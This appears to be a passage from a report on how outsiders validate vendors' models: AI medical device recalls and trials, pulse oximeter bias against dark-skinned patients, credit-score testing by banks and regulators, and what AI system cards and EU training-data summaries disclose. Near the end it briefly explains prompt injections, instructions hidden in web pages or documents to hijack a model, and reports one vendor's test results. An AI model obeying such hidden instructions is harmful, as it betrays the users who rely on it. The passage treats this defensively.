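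Part of the difference between the studies may come from hardware. Companies had recalled 12.1% of the products that combined software with equipment, but only 2.1% of those that were software alone. A scanner with AI inside can be recalled for a faulty cable, which has nothing to do with the model. Lee and colleagues didn't adjust for hardware. Ren and colleagues adjusted for problems reported after the sale. If poor validation leads to problems and problems lead to recalls, that adjustment would hide some of the effect of poor validation. The safest reading is that unvalidated devices are recalled more often, and that nobody yet knows how much of this the missing validation causes.

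Neither study shows how many recalls involved patients or settings unlike those in the vendor's tests. In the second study, the most common problem was how people used the devices, which affected 12 of the 43 recalled devices. This category could include use outside the operating envelope, but it also includes simpler mistakes. Recalls are also poorly suited to detecting distribution shift, because a recall corrects a fault in the product, and a model that works at 50 hospitals and fails at the 51st may have no fault that the manufacturer would recognise. Lee and colleagues couldn't count software updates that companies didn't label as recalls, so vendors may have fixed some models without those fixes appearing in the data.

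### Three devices tested on patient outcomes

Surveillance would be easier if each device came with good evidence of how it should perform. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) looked for clinical trials of every AI device the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. They linked only 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered prospective trials, in which researchers plan the study first and then follow patients. Of these, twelve had posted results, and three had trials that measured patient outcomes such as death or return to hospital. The 34 may be an overcount, since the article's table lists four of the trials as retrospective.

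Radiology accounted for 1,059 of the devices but only three of the trials. Across all specialties, 28 of the 34 trials used accuracy or another indirect measure as their main outcome. This is a smaller drawback here because an accuracy study can test an operating envelope well. The bigger problem for a hospital is that only nine trials reported results for any subgroup of patients. Five reported results by sex, four by age and three by race or ethnicity.

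The review shows that a hospital can learn little from the public record about the devices it buys, but it doesn't show that the other 1,323 devices are untested. The researchers found the trials through links in the FDA's summaries, so they would have missed any trial that a summary didn't mention, including many that began after clearance. They didn't search systematically for unregistered studies, and manufacturers may have unpublished ones. They also didn't compare AI devices with other devices, which often reach the market with little clinical evidence too.

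### Pulse oximeters

The history of the pulse oximeter, a much older device, shows how long surveillance can miss a failure that affects one group of patients. The device clips onto a finger and estimates the oxygen in the blood from how the finger absorbs red and infrared light. It isn't an AI device, but it relies on a simple model fitted to data. Manufacturers gave healthy volunteers air with less and less oxygen, measured the oxygen in their blood directly, and fitted a curve linking these measurements to the light readings.

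Manufacturers tested accuracy in much the same way. FDA guidance from 2013 recommended at least ten healthy volunteers, of whom at least two, or 15% if that was more, should have dark skin. The main result was the *root-mean-square error*:

error = √(average of (oximeter reading − blood measurement)²)

For most oximeters, the guidance recommended an error of no more than 3 percentage points. Suppose eight volunteers have a typical error of 2 points and the two with dark skin have a typical error of 5. If each provides the same number of readings, the overall error is √((8 × 2² + 2 × 5²) / 10), or about 2.9 points, and the oximeter passes. Labels did not have to exclude people with dark skin, so they were within the device's stated scope even though most of the readings behind the overall error came from other people.

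Oximeters became standard equipment in American operating theatres in the 1980s, and by 1990 there was evidence that they were less accurate in Black patients. *A review of the effect of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy* describes a study that year of patients on ventilators, in which Amal Jubran and Martin Tobin found that a reading of 92% reliably indicated enough oxygen in White patients, while Black patients needed a reading of 95%. In 2005, Philip Bickler and colleagues reported that some oximeters overestimated oxygen in dark-skinned volunteers. Their later work found the largest errors at oxygen levels below 80%, where a mistake is most dangerous, according to *Racial effects on Masimo pulse oximetry*.

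The finding that changed regulators' minds came from routine hospital records. In December 2020, Michael Sjoding and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a comparison of oximeter readings with blood samples taken within ten minutes. When the oximeter showed an oxygen saturation of 92% to 96%, which staff would usually consider acceptable, the blood sample showed less than 88% in 11.7% of cases for Black patients and 3.6% for White patients. In a second set of records, from intensive care units at 178 hospitals, the figures were 17.0% and 6.2%.

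By then, hospitals had relied on oximeters for more than 30 years. Complaints could hardly have revealed the error. A nurse who sees a reading of 94% has no reason to take a blood sample, so nobody learns that the true figure is 87%. Even if someone finds out, one bad reading proves little, because an oximeter that just meets the 3-point limit will be wrong by 7 points or more about once in 50 readings if its errors follow a bell curve. Sjoding's team could see the pattern because the hospital's records contained thousands of pairs of measurements along with each patient's race.

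Later studies mostly agree. *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients* found more undetected low oxygen among Black patients on general wards at US veterans' hospitals between 2013 and 2019. Checking a patient once with a blood sample didn't solve the problem, because an accurate reading earlier in the stay predicted later accuracy less well for Black patients than for White patients. The evidence on harm is weaker. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, a review, found it insufficient for firm conclusions, although patients with undetected low oxygen fairly consistently did worse than others.

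Sjoding's hospital study and most that followed combined readings from several manufacturers' oximeters, so hospitals can't use them to identify which model to stop buying.

The FDA warned in February 2021 that skin colour could affect oximeter readings, and asked outside advisers about the problem in 2022 and 2024. In January 2025 it published draft guidance that would raise the recommended number of test volunteers from 10 to at least 150, with a wide range of skin tones. The draft wasn't binding and didn't require hospitals to replace their existing oximeters. In Britain, an independent review published in March 2024 recommended advice for patients and staff on using existing oximeters, and stricter standards for new ones.

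### Registries and the ECRI contract

A *registry* could routinely make the kind of comparison that Sjoding's team made. Hospitals would send it each AI output and, later, the patient's final diagnosis. The registry would calculate the model's performance at every site, so a hospital with unusual results would stand out.

Suppose 40 hospitals use a model with a sensitivity of 80%, and the registry measures 60% at one of them. If that hospital had 200 patients with the disease, chance is a very unlikely explanation. If every hospital had only 20 such patients, about one of the 40 would score 60% or lower by chance alone. Small hospitals therefore still need more cases, but a registry shows them whether hospitals with similar patients have the same problem.

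The American College of Radiology, a professional society, runs a registry for imaging AI called Assess-AI, using data supplied by radiology practices. The registry compares the AI's output with the radiologist's report, which is available much sooner than a confirmed diagnosis but is a weaker standard. If the radiologist saw the AI's output first and accepted its mistake, the registry will count the mistake as a success. A biopsy or later scan would be a better check, but the result may be in another hospital's records.

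The FDA has been trying for years to build a broader system. In 2016 it funded a coordinating centre, NESTcc, to make more use of data from everyday care. The centre is part of a consortium that includes device manufacturers. It has since worked on an *active surveillance* programme, which would search health data for signs of device problems without waiting for reports. In 2024, GAO, the agency that audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that the FDA planned to start with two devices.

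Manufacturers could also do the monitoring. According to *From Bench to Bedside*, the FDA's draft guidance on AI devices recommends that they have a plan for tracking performance after the sale. They would then control the analysis and decide when a decline was worth mentioning, but would still depend on hospitals for outcome data.

A newer project would give the job to a third party. On 18 November 2026, ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, said that the FDA had contracted the organisation to help develop a way of evaluating AI devices in everyday use. According to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), he was looking for US hospitals to take part, but gave no timetable, contract value or hospital names. ECRI (2026) formally announced the contract on 3 December.

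*FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026), a blog post by a doctor who works on medical AI, describes an advisory group of hospitals, 12 months of data on devices in use, independent evaluation reports and public dashboards. ECRI will recruit hospitals until March 2027, so results are unlikely soon. Yesil calls the project a nationwide surveillance system, which sounds more ambitious than the framework Schabacker described.

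If the project works as planned, hospitals will supply the data, ECRI will analyse them and the government will pay, so the vendor won't choose its own checker. The project's usefulness will depend largely on whether the dashboards name individual products and show results for separate groups of patients. It will also depend on which hospitals volunteer, since the most likely to join are well-staffed hospitals that often test their models already.

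ECRI has also begun collecting individual reports of AI errors through a confidential network that has handled problems with medical equipment since 1972. It investigates each report, tells the sender what it found, and can warn hospitals, manufacturers and regulators about a hazard. Unlike reports required under the FDA's rules, these don't have to involve a death, an injury or a dangerous malfunction, so a nurse could report an alarm that has become useless. But reporting is voluntary and depends on someone noticing the error.

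## What outside validation of credit models has found

When a borrower stops paying, the missed payments show up in the bank's own accounts, so nobody has to notice and report the wrong prediction. Lenders have also used statistical credit scores for decades, which has given them a long record of comparing models' predictions with what happened.

### Two routine checks

The *population stability index* (PSI) measures how much today's applicants or borrowers differ from the *development sample*, the people whose records the vendor used to build the model. *Back-testing* compares the defaults a model predicted with those that occurred.

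To calculate the PSI, an analyst divides the scores into bands and adds up, over all the bands,

(share today − share in development sample) × ln(share today / share in development sample)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Lenders usually read a total below 0.1 as stable, 0.1 to 0.25 as worth investigating, and anything higher as a major shift. These limits are conventions with little theory behind them.

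Suppose a bank has made 10,000 loans using a bought score:

| Score | Development sample | Today | Added to PSI | Predicted default rate | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 620 | 10% | 20% | 0.069 | 8% | 160 | 240 |
| 620 to 679 | 20% | 25% | 0.011 | 4% | 100 | 150 |
| 680 to 739 | 30% | 30% | 0 | 2% | 60 | 90 |
| 740 and above | 40% | 25% | 0.071 | 0.4% | 10 | 15 |
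| Total | | | 0.151 | | 330 | 495 |

The PSI of 0.15 is worth investigating. More borrowers now have low scores, which by itself raises the predicted default rate from 2.4% to 3.3%. If about 330 borrowers had defaulted, the model would still have been right about every band. Instead 495 did, 50% more than predicted. The PSI would be 0.15 in either case because it doesn't use outcomes.

The model in this example predicts too few defaults but still ranks borrowers well. Analysts commonly measure ranking in three ways:

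- The *Gini coefficient* is twice the AUROC minus 1, so an AUROC of 0.80 is a Gini of 0.60.
- The *K-S statistic* is the largest gap, at any cutoff, between the share of defaulters and the share of other borrowers who score below it. In the table, 79% of defaulters and 43% of the others score below 680, a gap of about 36 points.
- *Bottom-decile lift* shows how heavily defaults cluster in the lowest-scoring tenth of borrowers. If that tenth accounts for 32% of defaults, the lift is 3.2.

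A bank can back-test a score it bought and calculate all three statistics with only the scores and its own outcomes. For the PSI, it also needs the vendor's percentages for the development sample, which in this example are four numbers. If the vendor won't supply them, the bank can use its own early applicants as the baseline. To check each input separately, or to find out whom the vendor left out of the development sample, the bank needs much more of the vendor's data.

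FICO, which makes the best-known American credit scores, offers mortgage lenders up to two million free scores to test before they buy, according to its *The GSE Data Is Public*. The scores are calculated from anonymised historical records.

### When banks vouch for their own models

Since the late 2000s, international rules have let large banks use their own models to work out how much *capital* (shareholders' money that can absorb losses) they need. A bank that reports lower risk needs less capital.

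A bank that develops and uses its own credit model has both the development data and the outcomes, whereas a vendor and a hospital each hold only part of that information. But the bank still vouches for its model to a regulator, and it gains if the regulator accepts a low estimate of risk. Studies of these models therefore show how incentives can affect estimates even when one party has all the data.

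*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) used German loan records and found that banks systematically underreported risk. Banks that gained more from underreporting did more of it. An earlier version of the paper put the shortfall at 0.5 to 1 percentage points. With a shortfall of that size, a bank that predicted 150 defaults among 10,000 loans would have 200 to 250.

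These errors are unlikely to be honest mistakes. *Risk weights, lending, and financial stability*, a companion study, found no such error for loans under the traditional rules, where a bank's own estimate didn't determine its required capital. Banks also charged higher interest on the loans covered by the new models, which suggests their loan officers knew the risks were higher than the models' estimates.

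In the United States, banks often lend jointly to large companies, so researchers could compare several banks' risk estimates for the same borrower. Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks’ Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, found that banks with less capital reported lower risk for the same loans. The pattern remained when they allowed for lasting differences between banks, such as some always being optimistic. It was stronger for large, risky and opaque loans, where an optimistic estimate saves more capital or is harder to challenge. In the paper's 2014 version, they found differences of up to 1 percentage point in the estimated chance of default across a bank's whole portfolio.

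Two competent teams can build different models, so some disagreement between models is not a sign of error. *Banking on Disagreement*, by Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, used confidential supervisory data and found that banks charged more for loans on which their risk estimates differed widely, after allowing for borrower and loan characteristics. This finding supports comparing a vendor's model with another one, which bank reviewers can do when the vendor won't reveal its model's design.

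### What the European Central Bank's inspectors found

The European Central Bank (ECB) supervises the euro area's largest banks. In 2016 it began sending teams to check models that supervisors had already approved. The ECB's *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021) reports 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks and more than 5,800 findings, about 30% of them serious.

For lending to households and small businesses, 67% of investigations found at least one serious problem with the estimated chance of default. For estimates of how much a bank loses when a borrower defaults, the figure was 95%. More than 70% of investigations found nothing seriously wrong with how banks counted past defaults. The problems were more often in how banks separated good borrowers from bad ones and turned past default rates into predictions.

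The ECB let banks keep using their models, but 74% of its 253 formal decisions restricted a model's use or modified its results. The ECB estimated that these limits, together with model changes approved during the review, would add about €275 billion, or 12%, to the *risk-weighted assets* covered by the models it investigated. Risk-weighted assets are a bank's loans and other assets, with riskier ones counting for more, and the capital requirement is a percentage of the total. At 8%, the increase would require €22 billion more capital. The banks' main capital ratio fell by 0.71 percentage points on average.

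Some of the findings behind the 12% came from unclear rules or from differences in how national supervisors had interpreted them, and the ECB sometimes required deliberately cautious figures until a bank fixed its model, so the 12% isn't a measure of dishonesty. Banks also had too little data on large companies, which seldom default, so they had to use default data from elsewhere. Some had trouble finding data that represented their own customers.

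An outside vendor has no capital requirement to reduce, so the size of these errors can't be assumed to apply to its models. But a vendor also gains from a favourable figure, so its figures are probably biased in the same direction. The studies also give reason for caution about deployers. A bank that buys a model to decide whom to lend to wants an accurate one, because it will lose money on bad loans. If the bank is instead using the model to set its capital requirement, it might welcome an optimistic one, and its local testing would give the regulator little protection.

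### How relying on a score can spoil it

In *The failure of models that predict failure* (2015), Rajan, Seru and Vig studied American subprime mortgages made between 1997 and 2006 that lenders had securitised, or bundled together and sold to investors. The investors saw each borrower's credit score and a few other facts. A lender that keeps a loan has good reason to find out more about the borrower, such as whether their job is secure. That reason is much weaker if the lender plans to sell the loan, because investors won't pay for information they can't see.

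Suppose 100 applicants all have a score of 640. Half have secure jobs and a 4% risk of default, and half have insecure jobs and a 16% risk. A careful lender accepts only the first group, so 4% of its borrowers default. A lender that plans to sell the loans accepts everyone, and 10% default. The scores haven't changed, so the PSI for these borrowers is zero. But people's reliance on the score has caused concept shift, and a model fitted to the careful lender's loans will predict a 4% default rate for the second lender instead of 10%.

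Rajan and colleagues found that, as securitisation spread, mortgage lenders increasingly set interest rates using only the information they reported to investors. A default model fitted to the early years predicted too few defaults later, especially among borrowers for whom the unreported information mattered most. Lenders' behaviour was only part of the problem. Falling house prices also caused many defaults, and default models have failed in periods with almost no private securitisation.

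A cutoff can have a similar effect. In 2010 Benjamin Keys and colleagues reported that, among loans with little proof of income, borrowers who scored just above 620 defaulted more than those just below. Loans above 620 were easier to sell, so lenders seemed to check those borrowers less carefully. Ryan Bubb and Alex Kaufman later argued that the cutoff came from lenders' own screening rules, not from investors. On either account, lenders checked borrowers with scores of 619 and 621 differently, even though the model rated them almost the same.

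Borrowers also change their behavior in response to scores. Some have paid to be added to a stranger's old credit card account, which can raise their score without making them more likely to repay. A vendor can't test for all of this before the sale, because some of it starts only once people use the score to make decisions.

### How Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac tested five scores

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy mortgages from American lenders and guarantee them to investors, so they lose money when borrowers default. For decades they accepted only one credit score, Classic FICO. A 2018 law made them set up a process for testing credit scores, under standards set by their regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA). This process is the clearest public example of deployers testing vendors' models.

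The FHFA Office of Inspector General's *FHFA’s Analysis of Credit Score Models Was Consistent with Applicable Requirements* (2024) describes how FHFA decides whether to approve a credit score model. A vendor pays a fee and submits its score. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac each test how well the score separates defaulters from other borrowers among mortgages they have bought. If it passes, they study how using it would affect their pricing, risk management and other operations, and also consider fair lending and competition. They then recommend approval or rejection to FHFA, which does its own analysis and makes the final decision.

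The two companies tested five scores, four from FICO and one from VantageScore, a company owned by the credit bureaus Equifax, Experian and TransUnion. In October 2022 FHFA approved two of them, FICO 10T and VantageScore 4.0. According to FHFA's *Credit Scores*, both exceeded the required thresholds for accuracy, reliability and integrity.

In February 2026 the Housing Policy Council, a trade group, published documents from a freedom of information request. The documents showed that both companies had recommended approving only FICO 10T and rejecting the other four, according to National Mortgage News' *Calls to rethink FHFA credit changes grow with FOIA reveals*. FHFA had overruled them and approved VantageScore 4.0 as well.

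FICO announced that its score had won because it was the most accurate, but acknowledged that FHFA had blacked out almost all of the analysis behind the recommendations. The companies might have rejected VantageScore 4.0 for reasons other than accuracy, such as the cost of running two scores. They hadn't told even FHFA which scores passed the second stage. The inspector general found that FHFA had done the analysis the rules required, but had no written procedures for its staff and no recorded opinion from the division that supervises the companies' safety.

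Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could use the test results, but others who rely on the scores couldn't see them. NAFCU, a credit union association, and other trade groups asked FHFA to release the analyses. FHFA instead had Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac publish historical scores alongside loan outcomes. The VantageScore 4.0 data came out in July 2024 and the FICO 10T data on 1 July 2026, nearly four years after FICO 10T was approved. Outsiders still can't see the original results, but they can now run similar tests.

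### FICO against VantageScore

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had both recommended rejecting VantageScore 4.0 and approving FICO 10T. In April 2026 they nevertheless began accepting VantageScore 4.0 from some lenders, and in September they began accepting it from all lenders. That month, 37% of the applications in Fannie Mae's underwriting system included a VantageScore 4.0 score, according to *Pulte targets FICO ‘monopolies’ while lenders shift to VantageScore* (Bolivar, 2026). In early October the two companies still weren't accepting FICO 10T.

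VantageScore says that its score is 13% more predictive of mortgage defaults than Classic FICO, and 15% more predictive during economic stress. Researchers at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, re-examined one of VantageScore's analyses. They objected that it combined the credit bureaus' scores differently for the two products and used only 2019 loans to borrowers with a Classic FICO score of 720 or less (National Mortgage Professional, *‘Great Credit Score War’ Heats Up*).

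The AEI researchers found Classic FICO slightly ahead on two of three measures when they used the full data and consistent methods. VantageScore was ahead on the third, with 32.9% of defaults in its riskiest tenth of borrowers compared with 32.0% for Classic FICO, a difference of nine in every thousand defaults. VantageScore replied that even a small advantage matters across trillions of dollars of loans, and that a stress test should focus on the riskier borrowers.

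The choice of loans matters because lenders used Classic FICO to help decide who got a mortgage. Suppose scores A and B each rate applicants good or poor, and are equally accurate. The default rate is 10% when both ratings are good, 20% when they differ and 40% when both are poor. A lender rejects everyone with a poor rating from A. Among the remaining borrowers, B still separates a 10% group from a 20% group, but A looks useless because everyone has the same A rating. FICO calls this truncation. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac have generally avoided loans with Classic FICO scores under 620, according to National Mortgage Professional's *FICO Fires Back*, so their data tend to understate how well Classic FICO works. Cutting the sample again at 720 increases the understatement.

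Prosperity Now's *From Scores to Signals*, a report posted on VantageScore's website, compares the same two scores on 44.7 million loans. Both ranked borrowers reliably, with default rates falling at every step up the scale. In about 1% of cases they disagreed sharply. Among 111,726 Fannie Mae loans that Classic FICO rated 740 or higher and VantageScore rated below 660, 5.97% defaulted, compared with 2.81% of all borrowers whom Classic FICO rated 740 or higher. VantageScore detected risk in these loans that Classic FICO missed. When Classic FICO was the much lower score, the default rate was close to average, perhaps partly because borrowers with low FICO scores needed other strengths to get a loan.

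The two newer scores are harder to compare. *Analysis of FICO Score 10T and VantageScore 4.0 predictive power* (Glowacki, Huff and Nunez-Magana, 2026) used the new public data on 46 million mortgages, but FICO commissioned the research from Milliman, the actuarial firm where all three work. FICO reports that its score outperformed VantageScore on all three measures in every year studied. Its K-S statistic was about 5% higher outside the pandemic years (for example, 42 points if VantageScore had 40) and more than 8% higher for the newest loans.

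An earlier Milliman study, also commissioned by FICO, reached the same conclusion in May using credit bureau data. VantageScore said that study was full of "statistical swindles", according to Hollier (2026) in *FICO, VantageScore Continue Battle*. VantageScore says its score beat FICO 10T in its own head-to-head study.

Few of these tests come from a party that both sides accept as neutral. VantageScore says FICO sponsored past events at AEI. VantageScore's *Missing the Mark* also says FICO indirectly helped pay for an Urban Institute study, which found VantageScore 4.0 only marginally better than Classic FICO. In an opinion piece in National Mortgage News, VantageScore says JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America, Bloomberg Intelligence and the rating agency KBRA found its score better than Classic FICO. None of them sells a rival credit score, but VantageScore chose which ones to cite.

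Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are the only testers of FICO 10T against VantageScore 4.0 without an obvious stake in either vendor, and their figures are secret. Their recommendation and the Milliman studies both favour FICO 10T, so it is probably somewhat more accurate. A neutral party still needs to check the 5% figure by repeating the analysis, which is now fairly easy. The tests from 2021 may also be slightly out of date because, according to FICO, VantageScore removed medical debts in collection from its calculations in 2023.

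### Choosing the better of two scores

Even two accurate scores can mislead if lenders may choose between them. Suppose each score is equally likely to be 20 points too high or 20 points too low, and the errors are independent. A lender that always uses one score will be right on average. A lender that picks the higher score for each borrower will use a score that is too high for three borrowers in four, and its scores across all borrowers will average 10 points too high. In practice the effect would be smaller, because both scores use the same bureaus' records and probably share some errors.

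In 2022 FHFA planned to require both scores for every loan, concluding that this would stop lenders from selecting the more flattering one. Since July 2025 its policy has been to let lenders choose between Classic FICO and VantageScore 4.0 on each loan for now, which it says will promote competition. It has promised to add safeguards where needed. Lenders must use the same model for everyone on a loan, but they can still choose the more favourable model for the next loan.

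VantageScore 4.0 and Classic FICO scores aren't interchangeable. Prosperity Now found that a borrower needs about 16 to 25 more points under VantageScore 4.0 to reach the same top tier. A bank that has back-tested a cutoff of 740 on one score can't assume the same cutoff will work on the other. Neither vendor's accuracy tests cover this risk, because each test uses one model for every loan, with no choice between scores.

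### Why credit is easier to check, and what is still hard

Lenders largely agree on what counts as a default, commonly a payment at least 90 days late. Hospitals have no such agreement on sepsis, and changing the official definition moved one model's AUROC by 0.09. Mortgage lenders can also test a new score on tens of millions of past cases, while a chatbot's answer usually has no recorded outcome.

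Rejected applicants are the biggest gap in the data. A lender could fill it by approving some of them at random. If a credit card company approved 500 people it would normally reject, and 12% of them defaulted at a loss of $3,000 each, the experiment would cost $180,000 before counting any interest earned. A mortgage lender would lose far more, and would be lending to people it expected to struggle with the payments. Most lenders instead estimate whether rejected applicants would have repaid, which requires assumptions they can't confirm from the data.

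Defaults also take time to appear. The public mortgage data include loans that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac acquired as late as September 2025, and many of the recent loans that will eventually default haven't done so yet. FICO 10T's reported advantage is larger for the newest loans than for all years combined, but the newest loans have the shortest records. FICO says, however, that these loans already have some of the highest default rates in the data.

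Recessions are the hardest test of a credit score, and the public data, which cover 46 million mortgages, include only one. The data begin in April 2013 because the bureaus didn't all have reliable earlier records of how borrowers' balances changed over time, which the newer scores use. As a result, nobody can use these data to see how either score would have performed in 2008. The one recession they include, the pandemic, was unusual because many borrowers got permission to pause their payments. As Prosperity Now points out, these pauses held down recorded defaults and hid some of the underlying risk.

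## What AI system cards let outsiders check

Unlike a credit score, a general-purpose AI model has no single task. A hospital might use one to draft discharge letters and debug payroll software, and often nobody records whether the work was correct. Before trying such a model themselves, most deployers have little information about it beyond its system card.

### A hospital reads three cards

Suppose a hospital in Slovenia wants a model to draft discharge letters in Slovenian from doctors' notes. Before paying for a test, the hospital reads the system cards that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google published for new models in the first three days of September 2026.

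Outsiders learn very little about training data from AI system cards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers the subject in one sentence, which mentions "diverse datasets" and filtering to reduce personal information. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with extra safeguards in Fable, the version for general use, is more than 200 pages long. It lists the sources in one paragraph: public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. Much of the rest of that paragraph describes how Anthropic's web crawler treats sites that don't want to be copied. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) found no meaningful differences in this part of the card for version 5.2, which Anthropic released in November.

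The vendors describe intended uses very broadly. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, recommends the model for browsing, software engineering, science and professional work, among other things. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) offers the models for "the most daunting technical challenges". Writing discharge letters fits OpenAI's description, as does almost any other office task.

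Some of the stated limits are more useful. Anthropic warns that "output quality varies by language", says the model's knowledge ends in June 2026, and reports separate results for multilingual tests, including one on Indian languages. The Slovenian hospital therefore knows it should be careful, but it can't tell from this how careful it needs to be.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* says that the model's knowledge runs to March 2026 in some domains but only to January 2025 in others. A hospital would want to know which date applies to drug safety. For other limits, the card refers readers to *Gemini 3.7 Flash*, which refers them to *Gemini 3.6 Flash*. That card mentions hallucinations (confident false statements) and occasional slow responses, then refers readers to *Gemini 3.5 Flash*, which refers them to the card for Gemini 3 Flash, from December 2025. The hospital has to open five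 cards and work out which older limits still apply. In its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), Google DeepMind said it hoped that more information about training data and intended uses would help developers build more robust products.

OpenAI is fairly open about how its tests differ from normal use. It built one set of safety tests from real conversations, choosing difficult cases that its existing models had handled badly. It warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic, and it runs the tests without some of the safeguards that customers get. But these tests measure whether responses follow OpenAI's safety policies, so a discharge letter can meet their standard and still give the wrong dose.

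OpenAI also reports results on HealthBench, which tests models on conversations about health and so is closer to the hospital's purpose. It corrected those results on 22 September, 19 days after publishing the card, because it had set up the test incorrectly. By contrast, the card that NVIDIA hosts for Gemma 4 31B, an open Google model, lists the collection, labelling and properties of the test data as "Undisclosed".

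The hospital can use these cards to rule out some tasks. Anthropic's card, for example, links to a list of prohibited uses and describes biology and cybersecurity requests that the safeguards block. But these limits mostly concern misuse, and the cards help much less in deciding whether the model will do a permitted task well, so the hospital itself has to test the model on its letters.

If a hospital's doctors check 300 of a model's letters and find no serious errors, they can be about 95% confident that the serious error rate is below 1%, because a model with a 1% rate would write 300 letters without a serious error only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). If the hospital sends 20,000 letters a year, a rate just below 1% would still mean nearly 200 serious errors. The doctors would have to check about 3,000 letters, again finding no serious errors, to be as confident that the rate is below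 0.1%.

### Training-data summaries under EU law

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required vendors of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, using a template from the European Commission. Regulators have been able to enforce this requirement since 2 August 2026. The Commission's *General FAQ* says the summary should help people with legitimate interests, such as copyright holders, exercise their rights. The template wasn't designed to show a hospital how much of the training data resembles its own cases.

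OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports "more than 10 trillion tokens" (words or parts of words) of training text. This is the template's highest band, so models trained on 11 trillion and 100 trillion tokens would fall in the same band. The only dataset OpenAI names is Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages. Where the template asks for the most relevant domain names, OpenAI lists types of site, such as research repositories and legal resources.

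The hospital learns a little more from the summary than from the system card. OpenAI reports strong coverage of English and "substantial representation across EU official languages", which include Slovenian, but gives no percentage for any language or subject. It also states that the same disclosures cover all later releases in the model's lifecycle, so the hospital can't rely on the summary to find out whether an update changed the data.

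Researchers at the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin and at Mozilla, which campaigns for an open internet, developed a way of grading these summaries. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, describe the goals as transparency and the protection of rights over content and personal data. AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* lists the current grades, from A+ to F:

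| Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad (Pleias) | A+ | A+ |
| Apertus (Swiss AI Initiative) | A | A+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 (DeepSeek) | D+ | D+ |

The lab had found 80 summaries and graded 64 of them. Only 11 got a B+ or better for usefulness, none of them from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or Microsoft. The high grades show that detailed disclosure is possible, but several went to organisations that set out to build open models and so have less to lose by disclosing. The grades reflect how well a summary serves the template's purposes, so a high grade doesn't guarantee that a hospital could judge whether the model suits its patients.

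The lab couldn't find summaries for another 46 models that it thinks need one. They include GPT-5.6 Sol, the main comparison model in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card. The list is preliminary, and some summaries may exist but be hard to find, since vendors have no standard place to publish them.

Companies that build their own products on a general-purpose model are entitled to more information. Article 53 of the Act requires the vendor to give them documentation of the model's capabilities and limits. This must include the type and origin of the training data and how the vendor selected it, though vendors can still protect trade secrets. A hospital that builds its own letter-drafting tool on such a model could ask for this documentation, but one that subscribes to a finished assistant would have to rely on whatever the assistant's maker passed on.

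### How many claims outsiders can check

Two studies from 2026 tried to measure how much an outsider could verify of what AI companies publish. One of them, Chaudhury's *From Claim to Check*, took 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 developers and scored each on six points, using only the information released with it. Only 13 of the claims (21%) were directly verifiable. The main problems were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test, and lack of access to what an outsider would need to repeat it.

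Chaudhury calls this a proof of concept, and the sample is small. Even if the 61 claims were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be between about 13% and 33%. Claims in the same document also tend to share its strengths and weaknesses, so the real uncertainty is larger.

Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance* used a larger sample of 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend). The claims came from 68 model cards on Hugging Face and 24 reports from HELM, a benchmarking project that Stanford University started. On a three-point scale, 38.1% of the claims were well supported, 20.1% were unsubstantiated and the rest fell in between. Safety claims had weaker support, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated.

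The 38.1% figure has a 95% interval of 33.5% to 42.8%. The interval accounts for sampling error but not for how differently another scorer might have judged the claims. The sample also mixes vendors' own statements with reports from a benchmarking project, so the figure may not hold for the latest system cards from the biggest companies.

The two percentages measure different things. A vendor can support a claim well by publishing a method and a table of results, without letting anyone repeat the test. For example, OpenAI tested its model against *prompt injections*, which are instructions hidden in a web page or document to hijack the model. It reports that the share the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. On these figures, the failure rate fell by a factor of about 18. But the attacks came from an OpenAI program, and an outsider would need that program, or a record of its attacks,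 to check the result. OpenAI also had an outside company, Gray Swan, run a separate test.

Comparing cards is difficult too. OpenAI warns that the scores it gives for earlier models may come from later versions of those models, so two cards can correctly report different scores under the same model name.

Neither study measured how many of the claims were true, and whether a claim can be checked does not show whether it is true. Chaudhury proposes a disclosure standard aimed at the problems the audit found. It could help with wording and missing methods, but vendors would still have to decide whether to share test cases they want to keep secret.

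### Whether the term fits general-purpose models

Most tests in system cards use exam questions, coding tasks and simulated conversations that were written separately from the training data. The usual reasoning about test scores assumes instead that the vendor set aside part of its data for testing, so that the training and test cases come from the same population. The hospital therefore has to consider three populations (the training data, the test cases and its own letters), and the published score describes only the test cases.

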